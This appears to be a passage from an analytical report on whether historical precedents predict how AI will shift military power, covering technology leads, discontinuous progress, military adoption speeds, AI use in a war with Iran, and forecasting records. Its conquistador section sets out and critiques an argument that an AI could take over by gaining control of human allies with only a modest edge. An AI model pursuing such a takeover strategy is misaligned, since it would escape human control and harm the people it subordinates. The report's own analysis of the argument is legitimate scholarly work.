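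As evidence, they compare two attempts at imitation. Britain's HMS *Dreadnought*, completed in 1906, made older battleships obsolete, and Germany had its first comparable ship in service about three years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005. China's J-20 followed about twelve years later, in 2017, and China was still struggling to make good enough engines for it. Gilli and Gilli note in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with only one engine.

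The political scientist Robert Farley objected that the two cases are too different to compare, because the *Dreadnought* mostly combined existing technologies in a new way, whereas stealth required cutting-edge research. Gilli and Gilli replied, again in The Diplomat, that many of the battleship's parts were new as well. Charles Parsons had invented the steam turbine in 1884, but turbines did not reach warships until the late 1890s, and accurate long-range fire control was only just emerging. And the F-22 improved on technologies that earlier American aircraft had used. It looked about as large as a marble on radar, compared with a golf ball for the F-117.

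They answer the objection well, but two cases can't show that complexity was the cause. Germany was Britain's industrial equal in 1906, whereas China was poor when it began trying to match American fighters in the early 1990s. Farley adds in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that export controls and intellectual property law hold China back. He points out that governments sign treaties against the spread of weapons because technical difficulty alone doesn't prevent it.

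For AI, the argument applies much better to hardware than to software. The factories that make the most advanced chips are at least as hard to imitate as a jet engine, and a spy who stole the plans would still lack the practical knowledge of thousands of engineers. By contrast, a thief with enough chips could run a stolen model the same day. A leader could therefore keep its advantage in chips for many years but might lose its advantage in models within a day.

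### How often does technology jump?

A lead is most dangerous when it appears suddenly. The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology to see how likely one is in AI (*Discontinuous progress investigation*, 2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The researchers collected examples that seemed likely to include jumps, such as the cotton gin and the atomic bomb. For each, they gathered past figures on something measurable, such as how much cotton one person could process in a day.

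The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The rise of 200 would have taken a hundred years at the old rate. It took five, so the jump counts as 95 years of progress. The researchers counted any jump of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred "large". They called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

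| Result | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a jump of more than ten years | 20 |
| All jumps of more than ten years | 88 |
| Jumps of more than a hundred years | 39 |
| Large jumps that were also robust | 14 |
| Events that caused those 14 jumps | 10 |

Nuclear weapons are among the ten events. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that over about a thousand years, explosives improved from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. Nuclear weapons raised this to about 4,500 times as powerful in 1945. AI Impacts estimates that the jump was equal to around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. A simpler calculation gives a similar result of about 5,600 years, assuming explosives had kept quadrupling in power every thousand years.

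This was the largest jump in the history of explosives in power for a given weight, but the researchers found no clear jump in power for a given cost. American bombers had already burned much of Tokyo with ordinary incendiaries in March 1945, killing about 100,000 people. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices, which helps to explain why the United States had only a handful of atomic bombs a year after the first ones.

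Other large jumps did even less for the people who made them. Germany's Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells higher than anything launched before, a jump equal to 227 years of progress at the earlier rate, but it killed only about 250 people and didn't affect the outcome of the war. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed within about a month.

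These results give only a loose upper limit on how common jumps are, because the researchers chose trends where they expected to find them. In their sample, each trend had about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, or a 1% chance of one in a decade. But military power depends on many technologies. If AI affected a hundred trends, we would expect one such jump per decade even if it did not make jumps more common. We could not know in advance whether the jump would be in a decisive technology or in something less important, such as how high a gun can fire.

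Progress in AI has been fairly smooth. AI Impacts found no jump in chess programs between 1984 and 2018 that equalled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It found no such jump in image recognition when AlexNet appeared in 2012 either, although it had only two years of earlier data for that. Grace's account of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic suggests how smooth progress could still produce a shock. Aeroplanes had been getting steadily faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until 1919, when one could fly far enough and crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Similarly, AI might improve for years with little effect on the pace of research, then have a large effect soon after it becomes reliable enough to run a research project unaided.

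### The conquistadors

Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* argues that many people use too simple a model when they assume that anyone who wants to take over the world must first become stronger than everyone else combined. Its main cases are Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the early 1500s. All three began with small forces and received little help from home.

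Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors' technology was better than their opponents' but not overwhelmingly so. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons, trained them and left. He attributes the rest of the advantage to strategic and diplomatic cunning, which the invaders had learned from earlier conquests. Pizarro could study what Cortés had done, while the Incas had never faced anything similar. An AI might therefore need only somewhat better technology and judgement than its opponents to defeat them.

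Critics answer that disease contributed heavily to these conquests. One argued that a society that loses 90% of its people is no longer really a civilisation, because nobody is left to give or carry out orders. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests might happen only in times of chaos, but he withdrew it after reading three history books. He also points out that disease did not help the Portuguese in Asia. The dates partly support him. Mexico's population took about a century to fall by 90%, so most of the deaths came after the conquest. But disease could wreck the defence without killing 90% of the population. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, the year before the city fell, and killed the new emperor.

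Local allies are a bigger problem for his argument, since by his own estimate they made up 98% of Cortés' army. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), argues that the Spaniards exaggerated their own part, and that peoples such as the Tlaxcalans were fighting their own war against the Aztecs. The written record makes it easy to repeat this mistake. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish accounts presented the conquest as a just war and made the native population seem exotic and childlike.

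Kokotajlo replies that an AI would have human allies too, and might end up in charge of them. This is a fair answer, because the Spaniards did end up ruling the people who had helped them. The conquest is therefore good evidence that a small group with unusual skills can take over a large alliance. But it is poor evidence that a small lead in technology can make up for a huge disadvantage in numbers, because Cortés and his 500 men won by gaining control of a coalition large enough to defeat the empire.

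The lead may not have been small either. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's original essay, one reader quotes a military historian who considers American weapons of the time thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia. Afonso had the smallest technological advantage of these conquerors and conquered the least. He took Malacca in 1511 with about 1,200 men but failed to take Aden two years later. The Portuguese controlled trade routes and fortified harbours but never ruled the great inland states.

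### The gap today

According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing clusters by performance in May 2025, and China had 15%. American organisations released forty notable models in 2024, Chinese organisations fifteen and European ones three. He thinks the gap between the leading countries and the rest could widen if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves.

The lead in models is much smaller than the lead in computing suggests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models of any kind by an average of about three months. The two averages are hard to reconcile, since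 many of the best open models are Chinese, so neither should be treated as exact. Anthropic's forecast that others would match its Mythos model in six to 18 months falls in a similar range, but the company was estimating its own lead.

In one well-known case at the short end of the range, OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Compared with the leads in Bostrom's table, the lead in AI looks more like the one in satellites than the one in atomic bombs.

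All these figures compare models that companies have released. A company may use a better model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might leave it uncompetitive even if it had the same models. By Segal's figures, the United States could run about five copies for every one in China.

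### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose two countries are improving their AI at the same speed and one is four months ahead. If research continues at its usual pace, users might notice that the leader's AI is better, but the difference would rarely decide a war.

Now suppose that the leader's AI becomes good enough to make research ten times faster. Its rival will reach the same point four months later. In those four months the leader makes forty months of ordinary progress. If *L* is the lead in months and *s* is the speed-up, the gap in capability when the rival reaches that point is

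*G* = *s* × *L* = 10 × 4 = 40 months of ordinary progress.

Forty months is roughly the time between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and the summer of 2026. If the rival then speeds up tenfold too, it will still be only four months behind on the calendar, but each of those months will contain ten times as much progress as before. If its shortage of chips limits it to a fourfold speed-up, it will fall behind by another six months of ordinary progress every month.

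Bostrom gives an example in which progress speeds up partway through. One project starts six months ahead of another. Each needs nine months to go from human-level AI to AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader then reaches superintelligence three months before its rival has AI that does most of the work of improving itself.

Two things could shrink the gap. The first is theft, since a rival that stole the leader's model would catch up in software immediately. The other is any work that AI can't speed up, such as waiting for long training runs to finish. If AI made 80% of the work ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would run only

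1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6 times as fast,

and the four-month lead would be worth about 14 months of progress.

The leader would also have to turn its better AI into military power within the same four months. New hacking tools don't need factories, so a short lead could be decisive in cyberspace long before it was decisive anywhere else.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated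 "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

These figures measure AI's share of the work, not how much it speeds up research. If AI writes 80% of the code but people spend most of their time choosing experiments and waiting for results, progress may hardly speed up. Anthropic itself has found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

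Outside evidence also suggests a modest effect so far. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results they judged. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose 17 points from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a similar rate of about 16 points a year.

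A steady index is hard to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up in research, or even a twofold one that had lasted for most of the year. AI may still be contributing, because the problems may be getting harder and AI may be making up the difference. If AI made research one and a half times as fast, a four-month lead would be worth six months of progress without AI. A rival could probably close that gap by copying, as DeepSeek did with o1.

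## How fast do armed forces absorb a new technology?

A lead of a few months in AI helps in war only if the leader's armed forces can put the better AI to use before their rivals catch up. If that takes decades, as it did with electricity, even a very capable AI will change the balance of power slowly, and past cases remain a fair guide to the pace. Much of the historical record becomes less useful if armed forces can do it in months, because in most past cases both sides had years to watch a new weapon and respond.

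### From the first machine to the decisive battle

| Technology | First working version | First use in war | Decisive use | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tank | British prototype, January 1916 | Battle of the Somme, September 1916 | Germany's defeat of France, May–June 1940 | 24 years |
| Aircraft carrier | Landing on an American cruiser, January 1911 | British raid on a Zeppelin base, July 1918 | Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | 31 years |
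| Radar for air defence | British experiment, February 1935 | 1939 | Battle of Britain, summer 1940 | 5 years |

The first tanks moved at walking pace and often broke down. After 1918 governments cut military spending, and armies argued over whether tanks should support the infantry or fight on their own. Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles had banned from having tanks, formed its first armoured divisions in 1935 and gave most of its tanks radios. France had more tanks in 1940, many with thicker armour, but it spread a large share of them among the infantry. An essay from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats this as typical of revolutions in warfare. New technology makes a revolution possible, but it happens only when someone works out a new way to fight and reorganises the force around it.

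Navies had to wait for better aircraft to fly from carriers, because few naval planes before the 1930s could carry a weapon heavy enough to threaten a battleship at a useful range. Treaties limited the number of carriers from 1922, and in Britain the air force controlled the navy's planes for most of the interwar period. The American navy spent the 1920s learning how to park, launch and land aircraft quickly, which roughly tripled the number its first carrier could operate. In 1941 the Japanese navy became the first to mass six carriers in one striking force, so CSET's essay is unfair to it in crediting American methods with a decisive advantage over Japan.

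Britain absorbed radar in only five years, although radar required as much reorganisation as the tank. Britain had to build a chain of coastal stations, connect them by telephone to control rooms, and train people to turn the reports into orders for pilots. But the threat of German bombers gave it a deadline and a clear task. Fighter Command was created only in 1936 and had few old habits to give up, which should have made the change easier according to Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory.

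War can also shorten the interval. At Amiens in August 1918, Britain attacked with more than 400 tanks and broke through the German front, less than two years after tanks were first used in battle. If Amiens counts as decisive use, the tank's interval falls to under three years, and most of the 22 years removed were years of peace. The table also covers only technologies that succeeded, so it can't give an average interval for new technologies. But it suggests that the delay depends at least as much on danger and organisation as on the technology itself.

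### The dispute over drones

Drones are a more recent test. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) examined three common claims: that drones favour the attacker by slipping past air defences, that they let poor forces match rich ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary. It rejected all three after comparing them with the fighting in western Libya in 2019–20, the Syrian civil war and the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Drones were vulnerable to jamming and air defences, they depended on expensive equipment and skilled people, and troops on the ground could still hide.

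Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, similarly argued in Military Times (2023) that the war in Ukraine continued a steady trend rather than starting a revolution, because soldiers adapt to new weapons by spreading out and taking cover. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half, but Germany's losses in 1943 equaled 113% of the tanks it had owned at the start of the year, and Britain lost 98% of its tanks in four days at Amiens. Biddle estimated that Ukrainian artillery, with drones to find its targets, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First.

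Biddle's assumption that artillery caused 85% of Russian casualties was plausible in 2023 but is now out of date. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, attributed 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to small drones. A month later Roman Kostenko, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, told the New York Times that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides. In January 2026 President Zelensky put their share of destroyed Russian targets at over 80%. These figures count different things, and two of them come from Ukrainian politicians, but in all of them drones account for most of the losses.

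If artillery's share of casualties fell from 85% to 30% and nothing else changed, Biddle's method would give about three casualties per hundred rounds, the same as in the Second World War. The front would be just as dangerous, but his measure would miss most of what was killing soldiers.

Production and adaptation have also been fast. Ukraine's defence ministry bought about 1.5 million drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. In 2024 Russia began using drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which makes them immune to radio jamming, and by the middle of 2025 both armies had them in large numbers. CNAS (2024), the think tank where Paul Scharre works, had already described how each side quickly copies the other because so many drone parts are commercial, so that neither gains a decisive advantage.

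Biddle's broader argument has held up better. Drones have changed how soldiers die and how far apart they have to stay much more than they have changed who is winning. In 2025 Russia captured less than 1% of Ukraine's territory, with enormous losses, which looks more like 1916 than a revolution in the results of war. Watling and Reynolds found that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets.

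Calcara and colleagues studied only large drones, weighing more than 600 kilograms. *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology*, a July 2022 essay by four of them, applied the argument to Ukraine and stressed how vulnerable these aircraft are. They were right about large drones. The Turkish TB2, which commentators had called a "magic bullet" after Nagorno-Karabakh, largely disappeared from the Ukrainian front once Russia organised its air defences. But their conclusion that drones do little for weaker forces doesn't extend to small, cheap ones. Ukraine had almost no navy, yet it used missiles and explosive drone boats to drive Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea.

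Small attack drones in Ukraine went from improvised weapons in 2022 to the main cause of casualties by early 2025. That is much faster than navies adopted the aircraft carrier, but about as fast as armies adopted the tank between the Somme in 1916 and Amiens in 1918. This is good evidence that armies at war adopt weapons in a few years, but it does little to show that digital technology has removed the old delays. Most of these drones also still have a human pilot.

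### How armed forces use AI now

In June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases with drones it had smuggled close to the runways in lorries. It said afterwards that some of the drones switched to AI guidance when they lost contact with their pilots. The evidence for other uses of AI is weaker. A 2026 commentary from Notre Dame's Kroc Institute says that Ukraine and Russia have both reportedly used AI to guide swarms of drones, and that Israel has relied on AI to find targets in Gaza, but it gives no figures.

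The largest known military use of AI began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. A spokesman for US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said that AI did the first screening of incoming data, leaving analysts free to check it (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of the command, then confirmed the use of AI and said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot (TRT World, *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*).

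Neither named a product, but unnamed sources told reporters that the main system was Maven, a platform from the data company Palantir that combines satellite and other intelligence and has Anthropic's Claude built into it. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026), which relays a Washington Post report, adds that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. One source said this had cut weeks of planning to almost real time.

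Seven weeks before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the American armed forces to become "AI-first". His memorandum for the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, sets up seven projects, including one on fighting with and against AI-enabled weapons, one on AI agents that help plan campaigns, and one meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Each had six months to give its first demonstration. Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he judges moving too slowly to be riskier than "imperfect alignment".

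The memorandum tells commanders to redesign their methods around AI, not merely add AI to what they already do, and so accepts a central point of the slow-change view. It also contains evidence that this is hard, since Hegseth had to repeat in January 2026 a Pentagon order from May 2021 that the services keep shared catalogues of their data. According to Air University, he has said that much of this data is still in silos. Courtney points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that Congress has also passed binding rules, which the people buying AI must reconcile with his demand for speed.

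Disputes with suppliers can also slow adoption, and a 30-day rule does not help if the government has banned the model. Hours before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to remove it. The company and the Pentagon had failed to agree on limits to domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Office work has changed fastest. GenAI.mil, a website that gives military staff access to commercial models, opened in December 2025 and had about 1.5 million users six months later, out of a workforce of roughly 3.5 million. TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'* calls them daily users, though accounts differ on this. No military technology in the table reached 40% of its potential users in six months. According to Fortune (2026), one senior official said that AI could draft a report to Congress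 in five hours, when it would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. But drafting reports with AI does not change how a brigade fights, and some of those reports may matter so little that saving time on them is worth little.

### Faster strikes, but no victory

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, an average of about 430 a day, less than half the first day's rate. Cooper called the opening attack nearly double the scale of the one on Iraq in 2003. Even if AI accounted for the whole increase, that would be only a twofold gain over 23 years, and some of it must come from other things, such as better weapons and more time to prepare.

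By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. But in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

The outcome does not show that AI was useless. Without it, the war might have gone worse or more Americans might have died. Finding out would require comparing similar operations with and without AI, and nobody has published such a comparison. The DoD Office of Inspector General evaluated how the agency that analyses satellite images had adopted Maven, but it lists that report as classified.

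The clearest evidence of harm is also ambiguous. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed at least 156 people. A wall had separated the school from a neighbouring military base since 2016, but military databases still listed the site as a target. In their early findings, investigators blamed old intelligence. It is not known whether AI also failed to recognise the school or people made the mistake unaided. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, thinks such errors usually come from unchallenged assumptions. If so, an AI system that copies the existing process would repeat them faster.

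### What Chinese military writers see in the way

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, want AI to help them match or surpass the United States by the middle of the century. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 journal articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025 for their RAND study, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. They searched 16 journals that the army or its researchers publish in, adding journals as they found them, and also read statements by senior officers. When they could not get an article's full text, they used the abstract.

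Most of the research concerned the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. The writers saw three main obstacles. First, their armed forces lack real data, especially on air combat and underwater fighting, so the writers proposed using simulated data or algorithms that need less data. Second, their commanders don't understand AI well enough to ask it the right questions. One writer in the army's newspaper compared AI to a violin, which sounds only as good as its player. Third, AI creates new weaknesses, because an enemy could hide flaws in the software, feed it false signals or attack the power stations that supply it.

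Wang and colleagues found reports that military units across China already use AI to manage supplies. They also found concepts for speeding up decisions in battle and for machines that fight as a team, but no evidence that either is in use. The Chinese army has begun some reorganisation, creating a force for its information networks in 2024 and a university to train technicians for that force in 2025.

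The RAND team acknowledges that this evidence has limits. Journal articles may not reflect what units do, and an army would keep its best results secret. The review also ended in July 2025, before the most capable recent models came out. Still, the data shortage that Chinese officers describe is plausible, because they have no obvious reason to invent it and China has not fought a major war since 1979. A better model would not by itself remove the shortage.

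### What war denies to AI

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war, explains why these obstacles might persist. He argues that commercial AI works well because peaceful economies provide the conditions it needs. An online shop records millions of similar purchases, learns within days whether its predictions were right, and operates under laws that its customers mostly obey. In war, data are scarce and misleading, major battles are rare, and the enemy changes its behaviour to defeat the system.

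In related earlier work, Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb argued that AI produces predictions, but someone still has to decide what matters and which mistakes are acceptable. A bank can decide in advance how many bad loans it will tolerate, but a government at war often hasn't agreed on its aims, so it cannot tell a machine how to weigh destroying a bridge against killing the civilians on it. They therefore expected AI to do best in routine work such as supply and administration, and worst in strategy and command.

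Lindsay's main precedent is the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for an automated shield against nuclear missiles. Computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels in the 1980s because he thought its software could never be trusted. He pointed out that programmers make military software reliable by repairing it in the field, and that some fly to navy ships by helicopter to do it. A nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs, and nobody could rehearse it realistically.

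Iran fits this argument fairly well. The United States had watched Iran for decades and spent a long time preparing its targets, so conditions for AI were about as good as war allows. The system quickly listed targets, a well-defined task, but it could not determine the war's aims, and at Minab the data were about ten years out of date. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation. Chinese officers have much the same worry about their commanders.

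Long wars can produce a lot of data, which weakens the claim that it must be scarce. By the end of 2024 one Ukrainian system had collected about two million hours of drone video from the front, enough to train software to recognise vehicles under camouflage. Newer models also need fewer examples of each military task, because they learn most of what they know from general text and images. AI coding agents might make some of Parnas's field repairs in minutes. But no model can infer from an old database that someone has since built a wall. Lindsay's argument is about what can be known in war, so recent progress has weakened it less than it would have weakened an argument about what machines can learn.

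### Can a machine command?

Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that more data and computing power will never make AI fit to command in war. They say that machine learning can only do induction, which generalises from past cases, while command depends on abduction, which looks for the best explanation of incomplete and puzzling evidence. In their view, neither kind of reasoning can replace the other.

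When an enemy unit's radios go quiet, induction predicts a withdrawal if silence has usually meant that the unit moved away. A good commander also uses abduction, looking for what might explain the silence, and considers that the enemy may be hiding a surprise attack. German forces kept radio silence before attacking in the Ardennes in December 1944, and Allied intelligence missed the preparations. The example shows why abduction matters, but also that human commanders are an imperfect standard.

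AI models released since 2023 make Hunter and Bowen's claim of impossibility hard to defend. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, found software flaws, which requires guessing how a program might fail and then testing the guess. Hunter and Bowen could answer that this only imitates abduction, but a general would care only whether the explanation was right. They also claim in a footnote that general AI exists only in science fiction and that no known research could lead to it, which is now even harder to defend.

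A narrower version of their argument still holds. An AI looking for software flaws can quickly check whether its guess was correct, because the program either crashes or doesn't, whereas a commander may never learn why the enemy withdrew, and the enemy is trying to mislead him. AI agents also did worse when a task had no clear test of success, as in the experiment with questions from unpublished papers. No army is known to have let an AI command a real campaign, so nobody knows how well one would do.

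### Measurements that would show a break with the past

The Pentagon intends to measure how quickly it deploys AI, how much its staff use it, and what Hegseth's memorandum calls "mission impact". Deployment speed and use could both rise a great deal without breaking from precedent, because armies have often bought a new technology long before it changed how they fought.

Reorganisation is a better sign, and outsiders can partly observe it. One measure is how many drones a single pilot can control in battle while the enemy is jamming them, which today is usually one. Another is how many staff a headquarters needs to direct a given number of troops. If a peacetime army halved its headquarters staff within three years and did just as well in exercises against an opponent free to cheat and improvise, it would have adapted faster than Britain did with radar.

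The effect of a new system is harder to measure, but it can be done. An army rarely gives every unit a new system on the same day, so it could choose at random which units receive it first and compare them with those still waiting. It could measure how long each group takes to strike a target after finding it, how often it hits the wrong one, and how soon the enemy recovers. In wartime, the time a rival takes to copy or counter a new use of AI would show whether the advantage lasts. In Ukraine, copying or countering a new use of drones has taken about a year or less.

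Minab is a reason to also measure how long a military takes to correct its target list after a change on the ground. If AI cut that time from ten years to a few days across a whole country, it would remove an institutional delay rather than a technical one.

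## How well have forecasts from precedent, and claims of novelty, turned out?

People have forecast future wars for more than a century, some by extrapolating from the past and others by arguing that the past no longer applied. Enough time has passed to check many of these forecasts. Researchers have scored individual forecasts of military technology, but the evidence on forecasts about war itself comes mostly from famous cases.

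### Forecasts of military technology

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored 81 predictions from the 1990s about the military equipment of 2020. The predictions came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a US Army planning project, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists rated predictions in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as real if anyone in any country had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally.

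The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensors, cyberwarfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Richard Albright had found a similar difference in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts about computing and communications were correct, compared with less than half of those in other fields. He suggested that computers were already improving at a steady rate in 1967, so forecasters only had to extend the trend. If he is right, progress in AI may be easier to forecast than most things that matter in war.

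Kott and Perconti scored dates leniently, accepting any date up to 2020. In a 2013 study of technology forecasts, Fye and colleagues found that only 14% of those looking more than ten years ahead succeeded, but they required the event to happen near the predicted year. A technology predicted to appear in twenty years, for example, had to appear between years 14 and 26. Kott and Perconti were stricter about caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made", which they ignored.

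Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count the technologies that nobody predicted. A forecaster could make twenty safe predictions, miss the one weapon that decided the next war, and still get a perfect score. Their measure also leaves out how much a technology matters. Three of the five sources predicted that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. One tested system would have made that prediction true, even if drones had never caused most of the losses in a major war, as they have in Ukraine.

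O'Hanlon graded his own predictions, the largest source of Kott and Perconti's statements, in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018). In 2000 he had rated how much 29 technologies would improve by 2020. "Moderate" meant a gain of at most a few tens of per cent, "high" meant roughly 50 to 100%, and "revolutionary" meant that armies could do important things they previously could not attempt.

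| Rating | Technologies given this rating in 2000 | Ratings he left unchanged in 2018 | Technologies with this rating in 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 24 |
| High | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | 3 |

O'Hanlon gave his own forecasts an A-minus, but only 19 of his 29 ratings were correct. Rating everything "moderate" would have been correct 24 times, but it would have missed the revolutions in computer hardware, software and robotics, so the number of correct ratings is a poor measure of how useful a forecast is.

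O'Hanlon examined the physics and laboratory research behind each technology separately, an approach similar to forecasting from causes and limits. This worked well for engines, armour and sonar, but it led him to underestimate robotics, which improved because small, cheap processors came together with an urgent need for drones in the wars after 2001. He also predicted better computers, but not how vulnerable armed forces would become by putting them in almost everything. He concludes that it is much harder to predict how organisations will combine technologies than how each technology will improve. Most of AI's military uses depend on such combinations, which his method was worst at predicting. He thought advances in computing could make the next two decades somewhat more revolutionary than the last two, and repeated this expectation for AI in O'Hanlon (2022).

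Forecasts of the wars themselves did worse. The American Conservative's *Grading the Pentagon's Joint Vision 2020* calls the Pentagon's 2000 blueprint for keeping American military supremacy "naive, shortsighted, and self-indulgent". This is an opinion piece, but the United States did spend most of the next twenty years fighting insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq. O'Hanlon himself notes that even the best armies still had no sensors that could reliably find enemy infantry at a distance, and no good way to counter rifles and homemade bombs.

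### The analogies behind the Vietnam War

Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, examined why American leaders decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send large ground forces to the South. Khong argues that precedents shape policy as well as justify it, because officials use them to define the problem, judge what is at stake and estimate which options will work. Sceptics think leaders choose a policy first and then look for a precedent to justify it.

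The most important precedent in his account was the Korean War. It suggested that a communist state was invading its neighbour and that American troops could stop it. It also suggested that China might enter the war, as it had in late 1950, if the United States went too far. That fear helps explain why President Johnson increased the bombing gradually and rejected the heavier attacks his military chiefs wanted. China sent engineers and anti-aircraft crews to North Vietnam, but it never sent an army to fight the Americans in the South. The precedent may therefore have helped lead Johnson into a disastrous war in Vietnam, but also helped him keep it from becoming a war with China.

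Record (1998), in *Perils of Reasoning by Historical Analogy*, blames a different precedent, the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. American leaders learned from it that they had to stop aggressors early. Record thinks this lesson served them well against the Soviet Union but misled them in Vietnam, where the fighting was mainly a civil war. He also thinks domestic politics mattered at least as much as history, because Johnson feared that voters would punish him for losing South Vietnam to communism. If so, a better choice of precedent might not have changed the decision to fight. Khong's explanation is more useful for understanding how Johnson fought, although protecting his spending on social programmes also gave Johnson a reason to avoid a bigger war.

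Vietnam then became a precedent itself. In 1984 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger set six tests for going to war, including vital interests, clear objectives and public support. Record considers them good advice for a large war against another state but too restrictive for the small operations that followed the Cold War. He thinks only the Second World War had passed all six. Leaders were too ready to fight after Munich, and some were too reluctant after Vietnam. Leaders worried about a rival's AI project could make either mistake. They would want to stop the project early if they were thinking of Munich, but might hesitate if they remembered that the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons that did not exist.

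Khong and Record both studied a disaster, so neither can show how often analogies mislead. During the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy compared a surprise air strike on Cuba to Pearl Harbor, and the comparison helped turn his brother's advisers towards a blockade.

### Listing likenesses and differences

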